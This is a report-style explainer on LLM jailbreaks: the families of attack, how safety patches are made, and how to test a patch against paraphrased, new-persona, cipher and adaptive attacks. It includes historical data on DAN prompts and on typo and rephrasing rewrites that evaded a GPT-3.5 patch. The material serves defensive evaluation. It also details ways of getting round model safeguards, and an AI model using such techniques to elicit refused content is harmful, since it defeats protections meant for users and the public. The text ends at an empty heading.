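# How well safety patches hold against jailbreaks, and whether refusals learned for one persona carry to others

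## Jailbreaks, their families and the ways they are patched

A chat model such as ChatGPT or Claude answers most requests but refuses some, such as those for help with weapons, fraud or malicious software. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets the model to answer a request it would refuse if the user asked directly. Developers usually respond to known jailbreaks with a safety patch, which is a change made after release to stop them, either by retraining the model or by filtering its inputs and outputs.

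Jailbreak patches, once of interest mainly to engineers and hobbyists, now also concern the US government. In June 2026, days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, US officials heard that researchers at Amazon and several other companies had jailbroken it. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, reports that the Commerce Department then barred all foreign nationals from the model and Anthropic cut off public access altogether. The model became available again after Anthropic added new safeguards.

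*SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, defines a jailbreak with a formula. An attacker applies a transformation T to a harmful request P to produce the jailbreak prompt T(P). The jailbreak succeeds if a judge, either a person or another model, finds that the answer to T(P) fulfills P. The judge compares the answer with P because T may have changed the wording past recognition. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer under a given attack.

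### How a model learns to refuse

A language model first learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text, and nothing in that stage specifically teaches it to decline requests. Refusal training does this through supervised fine-tuning. The developer mixes examples of harmful requests being refused with ordinary questions and answers, then adjusts the model until it imitates the answers. This takes surprisingly few refusals. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) cites a rule of thumb from earlier research that when refusals make up about 5% of the examples, a model responds safely to about 95% of toxic prompts.

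Preference training usually comes next. People, or another model, compare answers to the same prompt. The developer trains a reward model to predict their verdicts, then uses reinforcement learning to make high-scoring answers more likely. The criteria for a high score have changed over time. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, explain that for GPT-5 OpenAI multiplied a helpfulness score by a safety score, each between 0 and 1. A partial answer that leaves out the dangerous detail can therefore earn a good reward, so when a patch is tested on such a model, a non-refusal is not necessarily a successful jailbreak.

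The same paper shows how much a model's response can depend on wording. Two prompts asked OpenAI's earlier model o3 for the same technical figures about setting off a pyrotechnic charge from a distance. The model fully answered the one that read like an engineering exercise but refused the one that stated the aim a little more bluntly. Yuan and colleagues attribute this to refusal training, which had taught the model to respond to the intent a prompt implies more than to what the answer would contain.

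Research on models' internal activity partly explains why jailbreaks work. Work reviewed in *Why Do Aligned LLMs Remain Jailbreakable* (2026) found that a model can already tell harmful text from harmless text before any safety training, and that the training links that recognition to refusal. Jailbreaks can disrupt either the recognition or the refusal. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured two patterns of internal activity in the small open model Llama-3.1-8B, one that tracks harm and one that tracks refusal. When a second model had reworded the request, the harm signal dropped, then came back once Llama was writing its answer, too late to produce a refusal. When the attacker had disguised the request as computer code, both signals dropped, and the model's internal state resembled its state on a harmless prompt. Personas leave a different trace, which is covered in the section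 on why role-play attacks respond to patches differently.

### Competing objectives and mismatched generalisation

Much of the vocabulary for explaining jailbreaks dates from the first months of GPT-4. In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) proposed that safety training fails in two ways and tested this with attacks based on each.

They called one of these "competing objectives". A developer trains a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and stay safe, and a prompt can make these aims conflict. One of their attacks tells the model to begin its answer with a cheerful agreement. Instruction training rewards the model for following this harmless-looking demand, and a refusal would be very unlikely text after that opening. GPT-4 answered 22% of 32 harmful requests under this attack, but only 6% when the prescribed opening was a plain "Hello!". Another attack ruled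 out the usual refusal phrases and got answers to 25% of the requests, but to none when its rules were inverted.

Mismatched generalisation happens when a model's refusals do not extend to all of its abilities, because pretraining covers far more kinds of text than refusal training does. The standard example is a harmful request written in Base64, which encodes data as a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. GPT-4 was more capable than GPT-3.5 Turbo but less safe under this attack. It could read Base64 and answered 34% of the harmful requests, while GPT-3.5 Turbo answered 3%, mostly because it could not make sense of the text.

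A developer can narrow a coverage gap by adding the missing kind of input to the training data, although attackers can always use another encoding. Wei and colleagues argued that competing objectives are harder to train away because the conflict lies in what the training optimises, and a larger model trained in the same way would have the same conflict.

Their evidence was indirect, since they could not look inside GPT-4 or Claude v1.3, and both models are long obsolete. Researchers still use the scheme, however. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) sorts attacks by it, and *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic, attributes many later attacks to the same two weaknesses. *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal* (2026) adds some support from inside models,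 tracing one attack to a conflict between a model's tendency to continue text and the refusals it learned later.

### The main families

A jailbreak family is a group of jailbreaks that rely on the same device. Published lists group them differently. Xu and colleagues count seven types, some of which describe how the attacker produces the text (with a second model, say, or by mutating templates). Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues (2025), in *Guarding the Guardrails*, also count seven, but classify jailbreaks by what the text does to the model. Their approach is more useful for writing patches, because a filter or a retrained model receives only the text.

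| Family | Device | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Role-play and personas | The prompt sets up a character or a fictional scene in which answering fits the part. | Competing objectives |
| Instruction override | The prompt tells the model to ignore its rules, claims special privileges, or forbids it to refuse. | Competing objectives |
| Persuasion | The prompt argues for an answer by appealing to authority, urgency, research or sympathy. | Competing objectives |
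| Encoding and translation | The request arrives in a cipher, as computer code, or in a language that refusal training barely covered. | Mismatched generalisation |
| Rewording | The request stays in ordinary language but changes its form, for example to the past tense, to synonyms or to verse. | Mismatched generalisation |
| Machine-optimised text | A search program finds a string, often gibberish to a human reader, that makes an answer more likely. | Both |
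| Many-turn conversations | The user starts harmlessly and escalates over several messages, or splits the request among them. | Both |
| Combinations | One attack uses several of these devices together. | Both |

Wei and colleagues place role-play under competing objectives, arguing that DAN ("Do Anything Now") prompts work through dense instructions for playing a part. Giarrusso and colleagues link encoding to mismatched generalisation and put rewording in the same category. The entries marked "both" are judgement calls. An optimised string is unlike anything in the refusal examples, but the search for it commonly rewards a first line that agrees to the request, which creates a conflict of objectives. A long conversation pulls the model towards consistency with what it has already written, and may also differ from the single prompts on which many defences were developed.

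A jailbreak family's classification can also change after a patch. If the developer trains the model to refuse the personas in circulation, a new persona may get through because the training never covered it. The family then exploits a gap in the training as well as the original conflict of objectives.

Rewording a request needs no technical skill, but it can work as a jailbreak. The Star's *Why AI safety controls are not very effective* (2026) reports that researchers in Italy got past the safety controls of 31 AI systems by writing in verse.

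The most common family of jailbreak depends on who is attacking. In *Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering*, Liu, Deng and colleagues (2023) collected 78 jailbreak prompts from a public website and found that 97% used some form of pretending, which they defined to include mock research experiments as well as characters. Giarrusso and colleagues had 48 master's students attack a small Italian model, and role-play was again the most frequent element of attacks that combined techniques. Zhu and colleagues, by contrast, assembled 28 jailbreaks, mostly from experienced testers who had been attacking deployed safeguards, and 19 of the jailbreaks used ciphers. They selected these for an experiment rather than to measure how common each family is, but the result suggests that a developer who patches only what circulates on public forums will see a lopsided sample of attacks.

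Jailbreak techniques can work much better together than alone, which matters to anyone patching them one at a time. On Claude v1.3, Wei and colleagues got answers to none of their 32 requests by dictating the opening words, to 16% by ruling out refusals and to 38% with Base64. Combining all three got answers to 66%. Shida, Imai and Kansa (2026), in *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment*, report a similar jump on OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b, from 14.3% for one technique alone to 71.4% for three combined. These percentages are coarse because they count successes in only seven categories of harm (one against five), and the combination did just as well without one of its three techniques, the expert persona. Shida and colleagues interpret the result as mismatched generalisation, meaning that the model had learned to handle the techniques singly but not together.

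### Filters and retraining

A filter controls what goes into or comes out of a model without changing the model itself. An input classifier is a separate model that checks the prompt and blocks it if it looks like an attack. Other filters check the answer or the whole exchange. In one design from Anthropic, a probe that takes little compute monitors the model's internal activity on all traffic and sends suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier, which checks both sides of the conversation. Zhu and colleagues call classifiers of whole exchanges the primary safeguard in production systems.

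Changing a filter often involves training too, because a classifier is a trained model. Anthropic refined the biology filter on Fable 5 without changing the chat model behind it. The company rewrote the rules that separate blocked from permitted content, made new training data from those rules, retrained the classifier and checked that it still triggered on harmful material.

Retraining changes the chat model's own weights. The obvious way is to add the jailbreak prompts to the refusal examples. Consistency training is a variant based on the observation that a jailbreak changes how a request is presented but not its harmful intent. In *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026), the model learns to respond to a request wrapped in a jailbreak as it responds to the same request asked plainly.

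Xu and colleagues note that retraining adds almost no overhead to each answer, but that the developer has to repeat the work for every model. Defences that run alongside the model add overhead to each exchange. Either kind of patch can cause over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests.

### How far a patch can reach

Suppose a user reports a jailbreak prompt in which the model plays a crooked pharmacist. A patch might stop only that exact text, or it might also stop edited versions with the pharmacist renamed and the sentences shuffled. A better patch would stop the whole family of role-play jailbreaks, including those in which the model plays a smuggler, a rogue computer or a villain from a novel. The most ambitious hope is that the patch would also help against other families, such as ciphers, that don't involve a character.

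A patch's success at one of these levels is poor evidence that it will succeed at the next. Wei and colleagues saw signs that Anthropic had trained Claude v1.3 specifically to refuse harmful role-play. They write that role-play attacks on it never succeeded, though their results table gives a 9% success rate for one of the four popular role-play prompts. That is a strong result for a whole family, but under these prompts the model also refused a harmless control question. The training gave little protection against other families. For each of the 32 harmful requests, at least one of the attacks they tried worked.

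A universal jailbreak is a single attack that works on most harmful requests in a domain, with the threshold set by each study. The reach of a patch is a separate measure of how many attacks the patch stops. Anthropic described the June 2026 jailbreak of Fable 5 as potentially narrow and non-universal, but a patch for a narrow jailbreak can itself be broad or narrow. Anthropic suspects that no provider can currently achieve perfect resistance to jailbreaks.

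### Two questions about personas

A jailbreak persona is a character that would not refuse harmful requests and that the prompt tells the model to play. A patch that teaches the model to refuse known personas may or may not carry over to new ones. For example, a model that has learned to refuse the crooked pharmacist might still play a smuggler who did not appear in its training. This is the family level of reach applied to role-play, and measuring it requires a held-out test, which uses personas that the developer did not use to make the patch.

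A model's refusals may also fail to hold when someone assigns it a different character, even without intending an attack. A games company that wants the model to talk like a pirate would normally say so in the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before the user's first message. The model learned most of its refusals while speaking as a helpful assistant, and they are not guaranteed to carry over to the pirate persona. A model could refuse every user request to play a villain and still refuse fewer harmful requests as the pirate than as the assistant.

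Wei and colleagues gave GPT-4 a malicious persona called Evil Confidant, either in the user's message or in the system prompt. GPT-4 refused all 32 harmful requests when the persona was in the user's message, but answered 53% of them when it was in the system prompt. GPT-3.5 Turbo answered 88% with the persona in the system prompt. These results cover one hostile persona on two models from 2023, so they don't show how a model today would behave when playing a harmless character such as a pirate. They do show that a tester who tries personas only in the user's message can miss a failure of this size.

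## How to test how far a patch reaches

A developer can measure the reach of a patch by attacking the patched model with prompts that are less and less like the reported jailbreak. The results need something to compare them with, so the developer runs the same attacks on the unpatched model too. The test goes in this order:

1. Fix a set of harmful requests and use it throughout.
2. Ask the unpatched model each request plainly, with no jailbreak.
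3. Put the same requests to the unpatched model under the reported jailbreak, then under a series of increasingly distant attacks.
4. Install the patch, then repeat the plain requests and every attack.

### Choosing the requests and asking them plainly

Published sets of harmful requests need checking before use. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, inspected 160 requests that an earlier study had used to compare jailbreaks. They judged that one of the ten requests filed under political activities clearly broke OpenAI's policy, seven were borderline and two were clearly allowed. Another request in the set asked for tips on using adult dating apps, and a patched model that still answers it hasn't failed.

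Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) chose test requests more carefully in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, published by an industry consortium that produces AI benchmarks. They put about 12,000 candidate requests to 12 models and kept those that drew an unsafe answer from at least two. They then ranked these by how many models had responded safely, and had two reviewers pick 24 for each of 11 kinds of harm. Such requests can draw out harmful content but usually don't, so there are safe responses that a jailbreak could turn unsafe.

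Plain requests provide a baseline for measuring the effect of an attack. Maple and colleagues tested eight open models and found unsafe answers to 11.08% of plain requests and 18.65% of the same requests under attack. They call the difference, 7.57 percentage points, the Resilience Gap. The gap varied by subject. Under attack, the unsafe share rose from 1.56% to 16.67% for violent crime but fell from 20.31% to 17.67% for sexual content, so testing a patch only on sexual content would have missed the overall increase.

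### Six distances from the reported jailbreak

With the crooked pharmacist as the reported jailbreak, the test series has six steps:

- **Exact prompt.** The reported text, word for word, around each harmful request.
- **Light edits.** The pharmacist has a new name, or the sentences come in a different order.
- **Full paraphrase.** The character and scene stay the same, but the tester rewrites every sentence.
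- **New member of the family.** The model plays a smuggler or a rogue computer instead.
- **Another family.** The request arrives in a cipher, say, with no character at all.
- **Combination.** A new character makes the request in a cipher.

Apart from the exact jailbreak prompt, every test prompt should be held out of the patch's training data. A developer who trained the patch on edited copies of the jailbreak therefore has to write new ones to test it. For role-play jailbreaks, a further test, described in the section on new personas, separates the persona's name from its description.

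The steps are in a sensible order, but a patch may not weaken steadily from one to the next. Testing another family matters because resistance to one jailbreak doesn't reliably predict resistance to others. *aiXamine* (2026), an evaluation of many models, reports an average gap of 47 points between results on different jailbreak tests, compared with 13.6 points for tests of robustness to unfamiliar inputs. Combinations need their own step because techniques that rarely work alone can work well together, as Shida and colleagues found.

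Testing a safety filter on attack families left out of its training can show how much of its protection carries over, which testing on the training attacks alone cannot. *DARWIN* (2026) trained a filter against an automated attacker that kept inventing new strategies, then ran this test. As training went on, the attack success rate (ASR) on the held-out families fell from 54% to 26%. A comparison filter trained on a fixed pool of 50 strategies still let through 49% of the held-out attacks.

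### Average and worst-case success rates

For a jailbreak T and n harmful requests P₁ to Pₙ, the ASR is

ASR(T) = (number of requests for which the answer to T(Pᵢ) is harmful) / n

Most steps in the series use several versions of the attack, each with its own ASR. With ten paraphrases, the average over prompts is the mean of the ten ASRs, and the worst prompt is the paraphrase with the highest ASR. The average shows how well the patch works against a typical paraphrase. The worst prompt is closer to what happens after release, because an attacker who finds a version that works can keep using it and share it.

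The worst of 100 paraphrases will usually look worse than the worst of ten, so a report should give the number tried. The tester should also rerun the worst prompt on fresh samples, since its first result may be partly luck. It also helps to count the requests that at least one version got answered, because different versions may work on different requests, and an attacker who wants one particular answer can try them all.

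### Refusals, harmful help and useless answers

An answer that isn't a refusal can still be useless to an attacker. The model may agree to help and stay in character without ever supplying what was requested. A judge that only checks for phrases such as "I'm sorry" will count this as a successful jailbreak.

In *JailMeter*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) applied 11 jailbreak methods to 60 harmful questions and collected GPT-4o mini's answers. They discarded answers containing refusal phrases and labelled 330 of the rest by hand. They counted an answer as a success only if the model had understood the harmful intent and fully delivered what the question asked for. Their published scores imply that 73 of the 330 answers, or about 22%, met both criteria.

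The judges other researchers had been using did badly on these answers. The one from the JailbreakRadar benchmark caught 72 of the 73 real successes, but its scores imply that it also counted 233 failures as successes. A judge built on Llama Guard, a safety classifier, caught none of the successes and still had an accuracy of 78%, because 78% of the answers were failures. Accuracy alone therefore doesn't show whether a judge can recognize successful jailbreaks.

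JailMeter removes the padding from an answer before judging it. One model splits the answer into chunks, and another picks out those that bear on the original question. Two more models score the selection for relevance and conciseness, and the selection is revised until the combined score stops improving. A final model receives only what remains and judges whether it answers the question. This method was right on 97.27% of the 330 answers, compared with 87.88% for the final model alone. It also correctly marked all 100 answers to a set of harmless instructions as complete.

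JailMeter's rule has a drawback for testing patches, because it counts an answer that gives half of a dangerous procedure as a failed jailbreak. Maple and colleagues instead score each answer from 0 to 2 on two separate questions, whether it treats the harmful act as acceptable and whether it gives usable help. An answer that condemns fraud and then explains how to commit it counts as unsafe. So does one that endorses fraud but contains nothing usable, though JailMeter would probably count that as a failed jailbreak. Either rule is defensible, but the tester has to choose one in advance and use it both before and after the patch.

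Refusals and useless answers also need separate labels, even though neither does harm. If a patched model still agrees to harmful requests but gives muddled answers, the patch may fail when the underlying model improves, much as Base64 jailbreaks worked better on GPT-4 than on GPT-3.5 Turbo.

Even a good judge makes mistakes, and Chouldechova and colleagues give a formula for their effect. If the true ASR is α, the judge catches a share h of harmful answers and wrongly flags a share f of safe ones, then on average

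measured ASR = hα + f(1 − α)

Even if a patch stopped every harmful answer, the measured attack success rate (ASR) would still be f, the rate at which the judge flags safe answers. Maple and colleagues report that their judge missed 16.4% of harmful answers and flagged 37.9% of safe ones. The 37.9% rate can't hold across their whole benchmark, because the judge flagged only 18.65% of all answers under attack. The judge's error rate evidently depends on the kind of answer, and a patch changes the kind of answer the model gives. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, a judge is 80% accurate on two systems that both have a true ASR of 50%, yet it measures ASRs of 60% and 46%. A patch that left a model's true ASR unchanged could produce a similar gap, so it is worth checking a sample of answers from before and after the patch by hand.

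### How many samples to take

A chat model usually picks its words partly at random, so the same prompt can get a refusal on one try and harmful help on the next. In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (2025, later retitled *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*), Angell, Brinkmann and He generated ten answers to each of 10,329 attack prompts on 20 open models. A judge scored every answer from 0 (safe or irrelevant) to 1 (fully harmful and helpful). The scores didn't vary for most prompts, but they ranged from 0 to 1 for nearly one in five and spanned at least 0.75 for about a quarter.

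One sample per prompt can still give a fair estimate of the average ASR over many requests, because lucky and unlucky draws tend to cancel out, but it is poor evidence about any particular prompt. A jailbreak that works half the time has an even chance of being refused on a single try, so a developer who retries the reported prompt once and sees a refusal has learned very little about whether the patch stops it.

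Models also vary in how they answer plain requests. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, put 876 such requests to four small open models, 20 times each, and labelled every answer as a refusal, partial help or full help. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of requests got more than one label. For Llama 3.1 8B, a single answer matched the majority label 98.7% of the time at temperature 0, the least random setting, and 90.3% at temperature 1. Larsen recommends one sample at temperature 0, three at low temperatures, more at higher ones and ten when mixing temperatures. These sample sizes are meant for finding a model's usual response, and finding a rare failure takes more samples.

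Rare failures matter because attackers can retry. If a jailbreak works 2% of the time and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in 50 tries is

1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.64

or about 64%. A 2% success rate per try and a 64% success rate over 50 tries can therefore describe the same patch. Mixing up the two kinds of rate is a real problem in published work. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a paper that reported 89% for its own method and 31% for a rival, where its own method had 392 tries at each request and the rival had one. They also resampled plain requests to Llama 2 7B 50 times at a very high temperature and got at least one success on 83%, with no jailbreak at all. Some of those requests came from the categories they had criticised as harmless, so 83% overstates the danger, but it shows what retrying can do.

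The 64% figure assumes that every request has the same 2% chance. If one request in 50 always succeeds and the others never do, the average is also 2%, but retrying never raises the success rate above 2%. Real sets of requests fall between these cases. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) models the spread of chances with a beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1. Under that model, the share of requests still unanswered after many tries N shrinks roughly in proportion to N⁻ᵅ, where α here is a parameter of the curve. A small α means that many requests have almost no chance of success, so the attacker's success rate rises slowly with more tries. To estimate the curve, a tester has to sample each request several times.

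If a test finds no successes in 100 independent tries, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. The chance of seeing no successes at a true rate of p is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 3%. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of tries. At a rate of 3%, an attacker with 50 tries would succeed at least once 78% of the time.

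*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the rule to safety tests and traces it to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. It takes 299 tries without a failure to rule out a 1% failure rate, and 520 such tries still leave a rate of 0.57% possible. Those figures hold only if the tries are independent, and prompts built from a shared template are not. A standard correction divides the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation between their results. With ten prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1, 100 prompts count as about 53 independent ones, and the upper limit on the failure rate rises from 3% to nearly 6%. Kaur treats the correction as an approximation, but it applies directly to light edits, which are all versions of one prompt.

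### A worked example

The numbers in this table are invented. A developer has patched a model against the crooked pharmacist attack and tests it with 100 harmful requests. The developer uses ten versions of the attack at each distance except the exact prompt, which has only one.

| Attack | Average ASR before | Average ASR after | Worst prompt after |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (asked plainly) | 3% | 3% | – |
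| Exact prompt | 62% | 1% | 1% |
| Light edits | 60% | 6% | 19% |
| Full paraphrase | 55% | 21% | 44% |
| New member of the family | 51% | 38% | 57% |
| Another family | 34% | 33% | 52% |
| Combination | 66% | 61% | 74% |

The patch looks almost perfect on the exact prompt. It also holds up well against light edits, although one of the ten edited prompts gets answers to 19 of the 100 requests. Full paraphrases get answers to 21% of requests on average, and the most successful one gets 44%, so an attacker who rewrites the prompt a few times would get back many of the answers the patch had blocked. The patch lowers the average by only a quarter when the prompt uses new characters. The one-point change for another family is too small to mean anything.

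Without the "before" column, 33% for another family and 38% for a new character would look like similar results, even though the patch helped against new characters and apparently did nothing against the other family.

### Attackers who know about the patch

Every attack in the table existed before the test began. In adaptive testing, the attacker knows how the patch works, tries an attack and revises it based on the result. The attacker can be a person or a program. A program typically has a language model propose prompts, scores the target's answers and uses the best prompts to produce the next batch.

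*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) provides the strongest recent evidence that fixed test sets overstate robustness. It covers 12 published defences, most of which were originally reported to have attack success rates near zero. Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Circuit Breakers, which retrains a model to resist jailbreaks, failed on every test request. RPO, which adds an optimised safety prompt, failed on up to 98%. The attack success rate against MetaSecAlign rose from 2% on a fixed test to 96% under adaptive attack.

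MetaSecAlign and most of the other defences target prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads, such as an email. The evidence on jailbreaks therefore comes mainly from Circuit Breakers and RPO. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) cites work by other researchers who also broke Circuit Breakers, reaching a 100% success rate on both released models after three changes to an attack from the defence's original evaluation. However, that attack manipulates the model's internal representation of the text, which an ordinary user couldn't do.

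The gap between fixed and adaptive attacks depends on the attacker's resources. Nasr and colleagues assumed a large computing budget, picked the attack they thought most likely to beat each defence and did not try to measure how hard each defence was to break. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) found a smaller gap, again for prompt injection. On one small model, the best attack on each defence succeeded 21.7% of the time on average with fixed attacks and 41.8% with adaptive ones. On another model, the gap was 11.5 points. A low score on a fixed set of attacks should therefore count as a lower limit on what a determined attacker could achieve.

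Automated attackers can't fully replace human ones. On a subset of the scenarios that Nasr and colleagues tested, automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the participants in a human red-teaming competition collectively succeeded in every scenario. A developer with a small budget can at least spend some time trying to break the patch by hand, as Nasr and colleagues advise.

A failed adaptive attack is hard to interpret. According to Kaur, an expert who sends 100 prompts, adjusting each in light of the last, has run one trial, so the rule of three does not apply to the 100 prompts. How much the failure shows also depends on whether the expert could have broken a weak patch. In Kaur's illustration, if a campaign would break 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, its failure multiplies the odds that a model is safe by nine. If it would break both kinds equally often, its failure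 is no evidence of safety. Testers can check this by running the same kind of campaign against the unpatched model. If it fails there too, its failure against the patched model is little evidence that the patch works.

### Two harmless controls

A model that refused everything would pass every test so far, so a patch test also needs two sets of harmless requests, again run before and after the patch. The requests in the first set are asked plainly, to check for ordinary over-refusal. They should include questions that sound dangerous but aren't, such as how to kill a process on a computer. XSTest, a public test of over-refusal, has 250 safe prompts.

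The second set puts harmless requests inside the attack's wording, such as asking the crooked pharmacist how to store cough syrup. Maple and colleagues note that a developer may train a system to reject anything in the form of a jailbreak, even when the content is harmless. They did not measure this, but it is one possible reason why three of their eight models gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than to plain requests. Claude v1.3, which refused a harmless control question, is an earlier example.

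Wrapped harmless requests can also show that a model passed for the wrong reason. If the model can't answer a harmless question written in a cipher, its low ASR under that cipher may come from not understanding the text.

Suppose, in the invented example, that the model answered 99 of 100 plain harmless requests before the patch and 98 after it. With the pharmacist prompt, the number fell from 95 to 12, and with new characters it fell from 94 to 70. The model has learned to refuse the pharmacist's wording almost regardless of the request. A developer might accept that if the wording has no innocent use. The drop to 70 is harder to accept, because novelists and games companies also ask models to play smugglers. With new characters, the model now refuses about a quarter of the harmless requests it used to answer, yet it still answers 38% of the harmful ones.

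## Which jailbreak families outlast patching

The patch that outsiders have documented best is one OpenAI made to GPT-3.5 without announcing it. For *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected 1,405 jailbreak prompts shared between December 2022 and December 2023 on Reddit, Discord and prompt-sharing websites, and in public datasets. They tested a selection of these on three dated versions of GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, and the last version blocked most of them.

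### GPT-3.5 before and after November 2023

Shen and colleagues grouped the prompts by how similar their wording was. They took five prompts from each of the 11 largest groups, 55 in all, and asked 390 questions five times with each prompt. Another 129 prompts came from the smaller groups. The questions covered 13 subjects that OpenAI's policy restricted, including malware, fraud, political lobbying and legal advice. The table gives the average attack success rate (ASR), the rate for the most effective prompt, and the rate for questions asked without a jailbreak prompt.

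| GPT-3.5 version | Asked plainly | 55 common prompts, average | 55 common prompts, worst | 129 rarer prompts, average | 129 rarer prompts, worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 41.0% | 68.5% | 99.8% | 64.4% | 100% |
| June 2023 | 41.3% | 67.1% | 99.7% | 61.4% | 100% |
| November 2023 | 41.6% | 10.3% | 47.7% | 16.2% | 86.7% |

The model answered plain questions at the same rate throughout, so OpenAI had not made it stricter about the subjects themselves. That rate is high because some subjects were barely restricted in practice. The March version answered 97% of plain questions about political lobbying and under 1% of those about fraud. The system's reaction to jailbreaks did change. By November, a question inside one of the common jailbreak prompts was about a quarter as likely to get an answer as the same question asked plainly.

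Thirty-nine of the 55 common prompts now had an attack success rate below 10%. When Shen and colleagues put harmless questions into these failed prompts, such as the sum of 1 and 1, the model refused those too, so the jailbreak's wording was enough to trigger a refusal. They suspect an undisclosed safeguard, but outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI retrained the model or put an input classifier in front of it.

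The patch also weakened the rarer prompts, whose average fell by nearly three quarters. These prompts aren't a true held-out test, because only OpenAI knows which prompts it had collected.

Shen and colleagues then rewrote the common prompts and retested them on the November version. They translated the prompts into Chinese and back, had a language model rephrase them under two instructions, and added random typos.

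| Change to the prompt | Average ASR | Worst prompt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.3% | 47.7% |
| Translation into Chinese and back | 34.4% | 60.0% |
| Rephrasing by a model, instruction A | 37.6% | 68.7% |
| Rephrasing by a model, instruction B | 35.9% | 71.4% |
| Typos in 1% of words | 26.9% | 51.7% |
| Typos in 5% of words | 38.8% | 77.8% |
| Typos in 10% of words | 27.9% | 85.7% |

The safeguard evidently depended on particular wording, because one that detected the role-play in these prompts should have worked despite a few misspellings. The section on retraining explains this weakness. Typos in 10% of words produced the strongest single prompt but a lower average than typos in 5%, perhaps because heavy misspelling made some prompts unusable.

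All of these averages are below 41.6%, the rate for plain questions, so a typical rewrite removed most of the block but gave the attacker no overall advantage over simply asking. Rewrites may still help on subjects such as fraud, where the model refused nearly every plain question, and the most successful prompt in every row beats the plain rate. Beating a prompt's previous success rate took seven to ten rewrites on average, but only about two or three for the strongest prompts.

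### The DAN series

The oldest large group of jailbreak prompts was built around DAN. Shen and colleagues trace it to a Reddit post of 8 January 2023. The prompt tells ChatGPT, repeatedly and at length, to play a character that has no rules. Variants reached other parts of Reddit and Discord about a month later.

Around the same time, a second group of prompts began adding to the character instructions to ignore earlier instructions, claims that the model was running in a special developer mode, and demands that it make up an answer if it didn't know one. These prompts averaged 934 tokens (words or pieces of words), compared with 426 for the DAN group. Across the whole collection, prompts were longest in June, September and November 2023, when OpenAI released updated models. But longer prompts were only slightly more successful, and the difference could easily have been due to chance.

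Liu and colleagues tested four numbered versions of DAN in spring 2023, with 200 attempts each. DAN 5.0 succeeded 93 times, DAN 7.0 196 times, DAN 8.6 197 times and DAN 9.0 all 200 times. They attribute the oldest version's low score to OpenAI noticing the pattern and starting to ban it, which pushed users to write new versions.

The gap is wider than these totals suggest. Fifty of the 200 attempts concerned political campaigning and government decisions, where every jailbreak in the study succeeded because OpenAI enforced no restriction. Without those, DAN 5.0 succeeded in 43 of 150 attempts and DAN 9.0 in all 150. But Liu and colleagues have no measurement of DAN 5.0 from before the supposed ban, so it may have been a weaker prompt from the start. The results are consistent with OpenAI patching older prompts and newer ones evading the patches, but they don't prove it.

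The last prompt in the original DAN group dates from October 2023. Shen and colleagues think the group may have stopped spreading because of continued patching. By then, the idea of a character without rules had stayed in use longer than several of the prompts based on it.

### Newer models and elaborate prompts

Huang and colleagues, who built the JailMeter judge, used a smaller version of it to re-test 11 published attack methods on four Llama models and eight GPT models. The methods included DAN prompts, nested stories, requests disguised as code, requests rewritten in the past tense, many-turn conversations, prompts padded with examples of harmful answers, and prompts refined by an attacking model.

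Attack success rates generally fell as the models got newer, most clearly within a single line of models. Huang and colleagues credit better safety training. Some methods also did much worse than their inventors had reported, for a reason unrelated to patching. Repeated rewording had changed the attacker's question, so the model answered a different one without refusing. An older judge would have counted that as a success. Part of the difference between a success rate published in 2023 and one from 2026 may therefore come from stricter judging.

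Jailbreaks sometimes succeeded less often on smaller models than on larger ones, because the smaller models lost track of complicated instructions and gave off-topic or incoherent answers. Larger models could follow the instructions, so once a prompt got past their safety training, they gave the attacker what it asked for. The same thing happened with Base64 on GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. A developer who tests a patch on a small model to save money could easily mistake the model's inability to follow a jailbreak prompt for resistance to it.

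A model's age and size affect its resistance to jailbreaks differently, and its general ability is a poor guide to that resistance. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), reports an R² of 0.097 between models' capability benchmark scores and their resistance, so differences in capability account for only about a tenth of the variation. Davies attributes improvements in resistance to the engineering effort that developers put into safeguards.

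For the re-test, Huang and colleagues prepared their attack prompts with Llama-2-7B-Chat or GPT-4o-mini and appear to have used the same prompts on all 12 targets. An attacker would normally adjust the prompts to each target model, so the trend shows only that newer models resist attacks developed on older ones.

### Fixed templates against attacks that adapt

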